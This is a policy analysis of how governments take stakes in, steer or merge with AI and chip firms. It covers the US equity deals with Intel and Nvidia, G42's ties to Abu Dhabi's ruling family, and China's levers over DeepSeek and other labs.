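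The government has also taken a share of revenue. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China on national security grounds. Trump later asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% of the revenue from those sales, and Huang negotiated it down to 15%, according to Magzter's *TRUMP PUTS CHIP INDUSTRY ON EDGE WITH ARMTWISTING OF FIRMS*. Nvidia received the licences two days later. Its rival AMD accepted the same rate. In December the government approved sales of the much more powerful H200 to some Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. China then blocked the H200 purchases, according to Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*, so the 25% share was worth little.

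Officials could already refuse Nvidia export licences, and they used that power to obtain a share of its revenue. The revenue share gave them no new power over the company. Critics doubt that the arrangement is lawful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

| Deal | Money for the state | New decision rights | Leverage the state already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | Few; the warrants penalise one decision | Unpaid grants, and the threat to the chief executive |
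| US Steel | None | Vetoes over plants and headquarters; one director | Approval of the foreign takeover |
| MP Materials | 15%, plus a warrant | Few | Defence purchasing and the promise of a minimum price |
| GlobalFoundries | About 2% | Hardly any | Chip subsidies |
| Nvidia and AMD | 15%, later 25%, of some sales to China | None | Export licences |

### Forty-one companies

The Cato Institute publishes the most widely quoted count of these deals. *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (Lincicome, 2026) counted 12 companies in February 2026. Cato's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* reported that four new Commerce Department deals in October brought the total to 40. By late 2026 it was 41.

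Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies with federal equity deals, of which 15 had closed, four had partly closed and 22 had only been announced. News reports often say, incorrectly, that the government owns stakes in all 41. Cato counts each company once, however many agencies deal with it. It leaves out stakes in individual projects, such as a Pentagon investment in a gallium plant at an Alcoa refinery in Australia, because they give the government no stake in the parent company. It also leaves out investments by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency for overseas projects.

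In its February assessment, CSIS found that about $10 billion had been committed, nearly nine tenths of it to Intel. By its figures, the policy in early 2026 consisted of one large deal and a number of small ones. Cato opposes the whole policy and emphasises how quickly it has spread. CSIS is more sympathetic, arguing that companies in some of the industries involved cannot compete with subsidised Chinese rivals without public capital.

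There is serious doubt that Congress authorised these shareholdings. Fortune (2026) found that only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, and that no single ledger lists what the government holds. Cato Institute's *The Government’s Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation* argues that the laws officials cite mention grants, loans and "other transactions", but never shareholdings. When Congress wanted the government to own shares, as in the 2008 bank rescue, it said so explicitly, and it rejected that power when it wrote the CHIPS Act. The Commerce Department replies that the act lets it enter into whatever transactions are necessary.

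The critics have the stronger argument, but winning it would not necessarily undo the deals. Intel warned its investors that a court or Congress might declare the agreement void. Congress might instead authorise some stakes. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let a Pentagon office buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037, but the list does not include AI labs. Democrats plan to use their new majorities to investigate the existing stakes, although several former Biden officials want a permanent investment fund instead of a sale. The loss of Congress's approval weakens the checks on a president, which is a larger problem than these deals alone.

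### Proposals for a stake in the labs

No frontier lab has sold or given shares to the US government under these deals, but the idea has support from several sources. According to Mint, reports emerged in July 2026 that Sam Altman had discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI. He suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund so the public could share in the industry's growth. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% would be worth about $62 billion, more than twice the government's holding in Intel.

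A stake of that size would not give the government control unless it came with special rights, and a public fund would probably not answer to the Pentagon. OpenAI might also gain, because a government that expected to profit from the company would have a reason to help it, and voters who owned a share of the industry might be slower to turn against it.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed 50% tax, payable in stock, would go much further. If the government held half of the voting shares, it could block any shareholder resolution and would need very few allies to pass one. With their support, it could replace a lab's directors and, through them, its chief executive. That would be hard nationalization in substance, though a fund could instead collect the dividends and leave the managers alone. Sanders wants the public to own the wealth that AI creates, but a later president might use the government's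 votes for something else.

Trump has been noncommittal about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, saying "I might", but he has said more about Nvidia. On 23 November 2026 he told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems, including insider trading. He then told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". CBS News cites a Semafor report that he had raised the idea of an investment. Unlike Intel, Nvidia was not short of cash or waiting for grants, so the government would have had to pay for the shares or find another way to press for them.

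### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

By then the White House had influenced the choice of Nvidia's chief executive without owning any shares. According to Gândul's *Reacția lui Donald Trump după ce Jensen Huang a fost repus la*, Huang resigned on 12 November after The New York Times reported on his relationships with a subordinate and with a Chinese businesswoman suspected of links to Beijing's spy agencies. The following week the board's chairman said the directors did not intend to reappoint him.

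Trump publicly urged Nvidia to take Jensen Huang back as CEO, and on 23 November the directors voted unanimously to do so. Okezone's *NVIDIA Tunjuk Kembali Jensen Huang Sebagai CEO* (2026) reports that they acted after senior US officials, whom Nvidia did not name, told them Huang posed no risk to national security. Mediafax's *Trump a câștigat până la 15 milioane de dolari din acțiunile Nvidia* reports that Trump told CNBC he had persuaded the board.

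Trump had a strong reason to exaggerate his part, and the directors had a strong commercial reason to change their minds. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day Huang returned, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026), so investors badly wanted him back. The officials' assurance probably mattered because it removed the main argument for keeping him out, and only the government could give that assurance with any authority. Nvidia also needs export licences, and in the post welcoming Huang back, Trump said the company should continue its internal investigation into whether it had obeyed the export rules.

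The US government is Intel's largest shareholder, but it has promised to support whichever directors the board nominates. It owned no stake in Nvidia when it helped to reverse a decision by that company's board about its most important job. The intervention shows how little a shareholding matters when a company depends on officials for something else, though it does not give the state a lasting right to choose Nvidia's leaders. It also raised a conflict of interest. Trump's financial disclosures indicate that he may have held up to 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict.

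### Stargate and the Genesis Mission

The government has also endorsed large AI projects in which it holds no stake. Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, alongside Altman, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. The plan was to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately.

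Stargate's first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and Abu Dhabi's MGX. SoftBank took charge of the financing and OpenAI of operations. The US government had no stake, although the setting of the announcement made Stargate look like a national programme and Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help it get electricity. The only state with an interest in any of the four investors' stakes was the UAE, which has a related project at home called Stargate UAE.

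By September 2025, OpenAI was using the first part of a Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and the project's partners had announced five more sites. They said this brought planned capacity to nearly seven gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and investment to more than $400 billion. Most of the capacity had not yet been built. Private companies own and lease the buildings and chips, and OpenAI uses the computing power for its own models. Stargate gives the government no say over what OpenAI trains or releases, but OpenAI needs the government's goodwill on permits and power lines, as any company building on that scale would.

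The Genesis Mission is a government programme that Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The energy secretary runs the programme, and the president's science adviser coordinates the agencies. The programme is meant to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and 17 national laboratories in a single platform, where AI models can design experiments and analyse the results.

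Public money pays for most of the core, subject to what Congress appropriates, while companies contribute models, chips and engineers. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The order leaves open who owns the results, but requires the department to write rules on patents, licensing and trade secrets for its partners. The national laboratories' existing rules for joint research usually let a company keep what it brings and negotiate over what the two sides invent together.

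In February 2026 the department published a list of 26 scientific problems for the mission to work on, from fusion power to nuclear weapons. By then the mission had produced mainly plans and agreements. The order set an August 2026 deadline for a first demonstration on at least one problem.

Like the Pentagon's pilot contracts, Genesis does not absorb the labs. A lab can leave and keep its weights, its customers and its own research. If the department eventually had its own copies of frontier models and enough computing power to train new ones, it would depend less on the labs and might have less reason to seek control of them. The Manhattan Project built what no company could have built alone, whereas in AI the companies have most of the expertise and the department is asking for their help.

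### Control, or a reason to favour the firm

Some officials do want control. Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* cites a Reuters report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked for 51% of a start-up called Pure Lithium in July 2026. He reportedly said that the government needed control so that the Pentagon and other agencies could use the company's batteries. The company offered 9.9% and refused when the department insisted on 51%. It was able to refuse because it was not waiting for grants that officials could withhold and was already talking to other partners.

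The minority stakes have given the state little control over the companies, but an interest in their success. Once Trump had made the government Intel's largest shareholder, he could hardly let the company fail, and people close to the industry expected him to look for more ways to help it. SoftBank invested $2 billion in Intel in the same weeks, partly to please him. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, has asked who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. None of this proves that officials have favoured a company because the government owns part of it, since they chose companies they already wanted to support. But the incentive is obvious, and CSIS, which broadly favours the stakes, also worries about the government regulating an industry while investing in it.

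For AI, the conflict would be sharpest over model releases. If a public fund held $62 billion of OpenAI, an official who delayed the company's next model could quickly reduce the fund's value by billions. If the fund held nothing in Anthropic, the same official would have less financial reason to avoid restricting Anthropic. Altman's idea of equal contributions from every lab would reduce this bias, but it would give the government a reason to be lenient with all of them.

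That could change under another president. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, called the stakes in the AI supply chain "an important point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry seriously. The Intel agreement lets the Commerce Department amend its terms unilaterally to comply with future federal law, so Congress could give the government, now a passive shareholder, a more active role.

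## G42 and the ruling family of Abu Dhabi

G42 is the clearest existing case of an AI firm joined to a state. It is the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, the capital and richest of the seven emirates that form the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and its chairman is also the official responsible for national security. The US government, by contrast, is a mostly passive shareholder in the companies it has bought into.

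### One chairman, several offices

G42 was founded in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed. He also heads the country's largest wealth fund and oversees more than $1.3 trillion of government and personal money, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside secret crypto deal between Abu Dhabi ‘Spy Sheikh’ and Trump-linked firm*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran a data-analysis unit of DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. Reuters reported in 2019 that DarkMatter had employed former American intelligence staff to spy on the UAE's critics.

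G42 is a private company and does not publish a full list of its owners. Its known shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, the American investment firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, describes G42 as controlled by Tahnoon. He is certainly in charge, but the public does not know how many shares he holds, or whether he holds them for himself or for the state.

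Tahnoon also chairs MGX, which invests in AI companies around the world. Abu Dhabi's AI council, which he chairs too, set up MGX in March 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s board meeting* (2025), a report by the state news agency WAM, lists Peng Xiao among the board members, along with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel.

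| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tahnoon chairs G42 and MGX | Documented by the companies and the state news agency |
| Abu Dhabi's AI council set up MGX | Documented by the state news agency |
| G42's chief executive sits on MGX's board | Documented by the state news agency |
| Mubadala owns part of G42 | Announced in 2020; the size of the stake is not public |
| Tahnoon controls G42 through his shares | Reported; no public record of his stake |
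| G42 executives also act for Tahnoon's private investment companies | Reported by The Wall Street Journal from company documents |

The labels "state" and "private" are little help in describing MGX and G42. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026) calls MGX a private investment firm, although a government council created it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42 the UAE's "national AI champion".

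G42, MGX and the national security office answer to Tahnoon, but another brother, Sheikh Mansour, chairs Mubadala. Tahnoon answers to the president, who heads the family and could presumably dismiss either brother.

### What G42 does for the state

G42's first large public job was in health. In 2020 it opened a Covid testing laboratory with the Chinese genetics company BGI, and it later worked on a national programme to sequence the genomes of Emirati citizens. In 2023 it combined its health business with Mubadala's to form M42. G42, which Tahnoon chairs, therefore part-owns the company that handles much of the country's most sensitive medical data. That does not show that the security services use the data, but an outsider would have no way to find out whether they do.

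The best-known surveillance allegation concerns ToTok, a messaging app that became popular in the UAE, where the authorities blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok a spying tool for the Emirati government. The Associated Press found company records listing G42 as the sole shareholder of the firm behind the app. ToTok's co-creator denied that it spied on anyone, and the Emirati telecoms regulator said the country's laws forbid unlawful interception. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

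G42 also builds language models. The best known is Jais, an Arabic and English model released in 2023. Its first version had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading American models of the time. G42 published the model's weights, so it gave up any control over who could run it.

G42's computing business probably matters more to the state. The company's subsidiary Khazna is the UAE's main data-centre company, and G42 and Microsoft together supply cloud services to Abu Dhabi's government departments.

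### How Washington changed the company

For several years the US government refused to let G42 buy the most advanced American chips. Meduza's *Шейх из Абу-Даби стремится создать мировую столицу ИИ* (2026) attributes this to G42's close ties with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, which American officials see as an arm of the Chinese state. The New York Times reported in late 2023 that US intelligence agencies also feared G42 could pass American technology and Americans' genetic data to China.

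G42 gave way and said it had cut its ties with Chinese partners in late 2023. Early the next year it announced it had sold its investments in China. Some of the sale may have been a transfer within the family business, because press reports said Lunate, another company in Tahnoon's empire, took over the fund that had held them. In January 2024 a congressional committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider sanctions on G42. The company denied any connection to the Chinese government or military. According to Meduza, US intelligence officials remained wary even after the break.

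In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 (UA.News, *从石油到人工智能*, 2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about security. Microsoft owns only a minority of G42, so one director cannot outvote Tahnoon. But Smith can see much of what the company is doing, and Washington had reason to welcome an American company on the board.

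American export licences then set detailed rules for the chips. A licence that Microsoft received in late 2024 for a data centre in the UAE required the company to keep out staff from countries under American arms embargoes and anyone working for an organisation based in China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 itself buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

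The US government owned no shares in G42, but by withholding chips it changed the company's suppliers and investments and helped bring an American onto its board. The G42 case is stronger evidence for the power of export controls than the 18 days without Fable 5, because the changes at the company lasted.

### The five-gigawatt campus

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments announced a campus of AI data centres with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Commerce Department called the project, which G42 leads, the largest of its kind outside the United States. The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

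According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the US. In return, the US government would allow sales of about 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them to G42, Hindustan Times reports. The November 2025 licence therefore covered roughly a third of what G42 might have expected in one year. Most of the other chips would go to American companies with data centres in the UAE. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services from them.

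The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made the site look much less safe. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The campus is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. By September, according to Reuters' sources, Emirati officials were planning to spread the later phases across the country instead of building everything on one ten-square-mile site. They were also considering air defences, underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it was continually reviewing the details.

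The first phase has still moved quickly. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), a Khazna executive said in August that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement, and that the company would hand over capacity to customers in 2026. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gives the first phase as 500 megawatts, but Khazna, Reuters and OpenAI's plans all put it at 200. In early November, UA.News still described the 200 megawatts as a target rather than running capacity. Even if the first phase opens on time, it will be only 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts.

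### Emirati money in American labs

Abu Dhabi has invested in American AI labs as well as hosting their computers. MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (through its owner, SpaceX), three of the four best-known American frontier labs. By July 2026, MGX had raised $49 billion for its first fund, partly from investors outside the Gulf. Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told staff that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that the company would struggle to stay at the frontier without it.

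OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026 depended heavily on the same investors. Funds from the UAE discussed investing as much as $10 billion in total, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). OpenAI then cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Emirati investors would lead the round. OpenAI had received the first $11 billion, including money from MGX, by 6 November, according to Reuters. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives a later total of $15 billion. None of these reports gives the amount the Emirati funds finally paid.

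Even the full $10 billion would have bought only about 0.8% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion, and no one has reported that the investors received a board seat or a veto. Their influence is more likely to come from OpenAI's need for more money. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine, so $15 billion would cover about four months at that rate. Yicai's *OpenAI即将完成由阿联酋投资方领投的一轮最高规模达300亿美元的融资* (2026), a brief report, said the deal would also give OpenAI more computing power from the UAE. OpenAI would find it harder to refuse an investor that supplies both cash and compute than one that holds only a small block of shares.

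OpenAI is also selling more to Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family is therefore its customer as well as its investor and landlord. On 2 November OpenAI announced its partnership with G42 and the state oil company, ADNOC, which already had its own 70-billion-parameter model, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the same day OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's government announced a project to convert some regulations and procedures into a form that AI systems can process, starting with food imports. Mubadala agreed to use OpenAI's models to analyse investments. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) connects these agreements to the funding talks.

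### World Liberty Financial

On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later. The buyers paid half up front, and $187 million of that went to companies linked to the Trump family. At least $31 million more went to companies linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman of G42 joined World Liberty's five-member board, where Trump's son Eric and Witkoff's son Zach also sat.

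In May 2025, the month of the chip agreement, it emerged that MGX was using World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each unit of USD1 is meant to be worth a dollar, and World Liberty invests the dollars behind it. If the $2 billion stayed in USD1 and earned 4%, World Liberty would make about $80 million a year.

In 2026, another of Tahnoon's companies took 49% of the holding company behind World Liberty's planned bank, while a Trump family company held 38%, as Andersen (2026) reports in *Shejkens maktdrag*. American regulators let the bank go ahead but made Tahnoon's company sign a rare agreement not to interfere in the bank's management, according to Minval Politika's *Шейх из Абу-Даби вложился в криптобанк семьи Трампа*. The regulators evidently thought that a 49% shareholder would otherwise have some control.

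Trump said he did not know the details of the original deal and that his sons and family were handling it. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty has denied any link between its business and US policy. According to ITC.ua's *Предательство по-американски*, the investors said that none of the money came from G42 and that nobody had discussed the deal with Trump. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the deal corruption and demanded that the government withdraw its approval of the chip sales.

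The dates fit the suspicion that Tahnoon's investment helped him get the chips, but they don't prove it. The administration had other reasons to agree, including the promised investment in American data centres and the break with China. Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, which has no known stake in World Liberty, received permission for the same number of chips on the same day as G42. That is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because Saudi Arabia's wealth fund is a large investor in the firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. The president's family clearly had a large financial interest in good relations with a foreign security chief whose company needed the Trump administration's permission to buy chips.

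### Two governments, six questions

The questions asked earlier about the American labs and Lockheed Martin need two columns for G42, because some answers involve Abu Dhabi and others involve the United States.

| Question | Abu Dhabi's hold on G42 | American hold on G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the firm? | Tahnoon, by most accounts, and Mubadala | Microsoft and Silver Lake have minority stakes |
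| Who holds the weights? | G42, for its own models | American labs, for the leading models that Abu Dhabi uses |
| Who has release authority? | G42, for its own models | The labs, and US officials through export controls |
| Who sets permitted uses? | The Emirati state | The labs' usage policies and the chip licences |
| Who allocates compute? | G42, for its own data centres | US officials decide how many chips arrive and on what terms |
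| Who clears or appoints key staff? | Tahnoon | Microsoft has one director; licences can exclude some staff |

G42 has merged with the Emirati state as completely as a company can. Its chairman is the national security adviser, so it cannot refuse his requests, and the exit test is almost meaningless here. No one outside has seen G42 openly refuse the government anything, and there is no reason to expect it to.

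G42 would also struggle to refuse the US government. It had to choose between its Chinese suppliers and American chips, and it needed the chips to build the campus. American officials therefore hold something close to lasting decision rights over its compute, although G42 could in principle return to Chinese suppliers and accept worse hardware.

### What carries over

Abu Dhabi's ruling family was in charge of G42 from the beginning, so the company is poor evidence about whether an independent lab will lose its independence. It is an example of what a finished merger can look like, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a government is to absorb a company with its own investors, managers and customers.

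Democracies have rules against this combination of jobs. Without a waiver, an American national security adviser who chaired an AI company would commit a crime by taking part in official decisions that affected its profits. The UAE has no independent legislature that could investigate Tahnoon's businesses, and it is hard to imagine an Emirati judge blocking his orders as Judge Lin blocked Hegseth's. But the American conflict-of-interest law does not cover the president, and World Liberty shows that a president's family can do business with people who want something from his government. In a democracy, public power and private money are more likely to mix at the very top than in an appointed official like Tahnoon.

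The merger has not put Abu Dhabi at the frontier either. After eight years under one of the richest men in the world, G42 still relies on American chips, and the state oil company uses OpenAI's platform. A government can therefore have complete control of its national AI company and still depend on foreign companies for the best models. This doesn't show that state control holds a lab back, because a country of about eleven million people might have fallen short under any arrangement.

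That dependence limits what Tahnoon can do, since an American lab could withdraw a model and the Commerce Department could stop a shipment. A US government that merged with OpenAI or Anthropic would face much weaker limits of this kind. It would still need chips made in Taiwan, but the weights, most of the data centres and the export licences would already be under American control.

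## How China directs private AI labs

The Chinese state has more ways to influence DeepSeek, China's best-known AI lab, than the US government has to influence OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best American models at a much lower reported cost. The state has this influence even though DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the lab out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside money until 2026. No Chinese official has a position at DeepSeek comparable to that of the man in Abu Dhabi who runs both the national AI company and national security.

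### Registration, Party committees and golden shares

Since August 2023, companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have generally had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. The chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

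This gives the state authority over the release of public AI services in China. That authority does not cover models a company keeps from the Chinese public, and it has not stopped labs from publishing their models' weights. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), most Chinese labs publish them, and anyone abroad can run DeepSeek's published models beyond the regulator's reach.

The Communist Party also works inside companies, which must by law support Party organisations among their staff. In April 2018, regulators shut down a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, now one of China's main AI developers. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen the Party's work at the company. A Party committee gives officials a channel to managers, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a committee has changed a company's decision, at DeepSeek or elsewhere.

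Golden shares are easier to trace. In April 2021, a state company partly owned by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that the regulator's fund had taken a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both investments gave officials a say over news and video, but neither was in an AI lab.

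### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's first funding round, in June 2026, gave the state something that looks like a golden share. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The exception was the government-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and received votes without a lock-up, according to a report by The Information cited in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Reuters could not verify those terms.

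The fund invested about $150 million at a valuation of more than $50 billion, which gave it roughly 0.3% of DeepSeek. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that Liang held nearly 90% before the round and kept control afterwards. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* concludes that anyone doing business with the lab is really dealing with Liang and Beijing. A 0.3% vote cannot explain that influence, though the conclusion may still be true. Unlike a golden share, the stake carries no reported veto.

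The state's financial interest in DeepSeek grew much faster than its formal say in the company during the second funding round that autumn. State-linked investors supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile, a state telephone company, put in 8 billion yuan, eight times as much as the national fund had in June. But 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that most outside investors again had no votes, that DeepSeek barely negotiated its terms, and that some state investors stayed out because of the deal's structure.

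### Contracts, chips and passports

The state also steers companies through what it buys. Officials do not have to order a company to abandon American suppliers if doing so wins it contracts. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private hardware maker, advertises domestic components and builds mainly on Huawei's chips. It won one of the largest army contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025).

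Officials have intervened more directly in labs' use of computing power. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. After repeated technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). Beijing has since issued guidance to limit labs' use of foreign chips and blocked purchases of Nvidia's H200. It is also building a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centres. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) forecasts that such policies will help Chinese AI overall but calls the allocation of chips to companies inefficient.

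Of China's controls on private AI labs, restrictions on staff probably go furthest beyond anything in the United States. In March 2025, news outlets reported that some DeepSeek researchers had surrendered their passports and could not travel abroad freely. High-Flyer was holding the passports, according to NDTV, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were also screening potential investors before they could meet its managers. By May 2026 the travel limits had spread to other private AI companies, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the line between company policy and government guidance as blurred in practice.

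### Why Beijing might prefer steering

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize labs because it has many milder tools. A takeover could also drive out researchers, as jhallard warned about American labs. A nationalized lab that spent its time reporting to officials might fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

DeepSeek's recent history gives some support to the argument about talent. It lost important researchers to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and ciw.news says it raised its first funding round mainly to keep the rest. But those researchers moved to other Chinese companies. If the state took over every leading lab and kept the travel limits, they would have fewer places to go, so the threat of departures restrains Beijing less than it restrains Washington.

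The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. A lab becomes strategically indispensable and resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or social unrest.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
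4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
5. Beijing loses control of computing power because labs rely on offshore clusters, foreign cloud services or foreign capital.

Even then, The Cairo Review expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and controlled allocation of chips before any formal seizure. The essay defines its conditions for a takeover as loosely as its triggers for the United States. American sanctions have limited China's supply of chips for years, and Anthropic's Mythos arguably marked a dangerous threshold, yet Beijing has not taken over a leading lab. That fits a preference for steering labs, but it could also mean that Beijing did not consider these events serious enough.

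### The case that the labs already belong to the state

Many American officials think it hardly matters whether the Chinese state owns AI labs or only steers them, because private ownership would not stop it from getting what it needs. Their argument rests on military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of making civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. A lab asked to assist could not expect a court to protect it the way Judge Lin protected Anthropic.

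The Pentagon applied this reasoning in June 2026, when it added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies", citing their affiliation with China's industry ministry. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* explains that the Pentagon did not need to show any direct relationship with the army. The listing therefore adds little evidence about what either company has done for the military, and restates the theory that the military can use any large Chinese technology company. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the companies rejected the label.

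The theory describes the broad demands that the Chinese state could make of AI labs, but a lab has not merged with the state if those powers go unused. To show a merger, we would need evidence that officials control a particular lab's important choices.

### What the military record shows

The Chinese army wants to use Chinese labs' models, though the Cairo Review claims there is "no evidence" that the labs have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related army procurement documents from three years. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025, an army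 laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the US bars from export to China, for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

These documents are requests, so they do not show what the army received or how well it worked. They also provide little evidence of DeepSeek's own role. Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models, but other companies won the contracts to build them. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a contractor can use them without its help or permission. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese researchers have also used OpenAI and Anthropic models to advance defence work, which does not mean that either company works for the Chinese army.

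American officials have accused individual labs of aiding China's military. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing lab, under export restrictions in January 2025 for aiding military modernisation. In June 2025, a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations that went beyond access to its open models, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. The official also said that DeepSeek had served army research institutions and appeared more than 150 times in military-linked procurement records. Reuters could not verify the records, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

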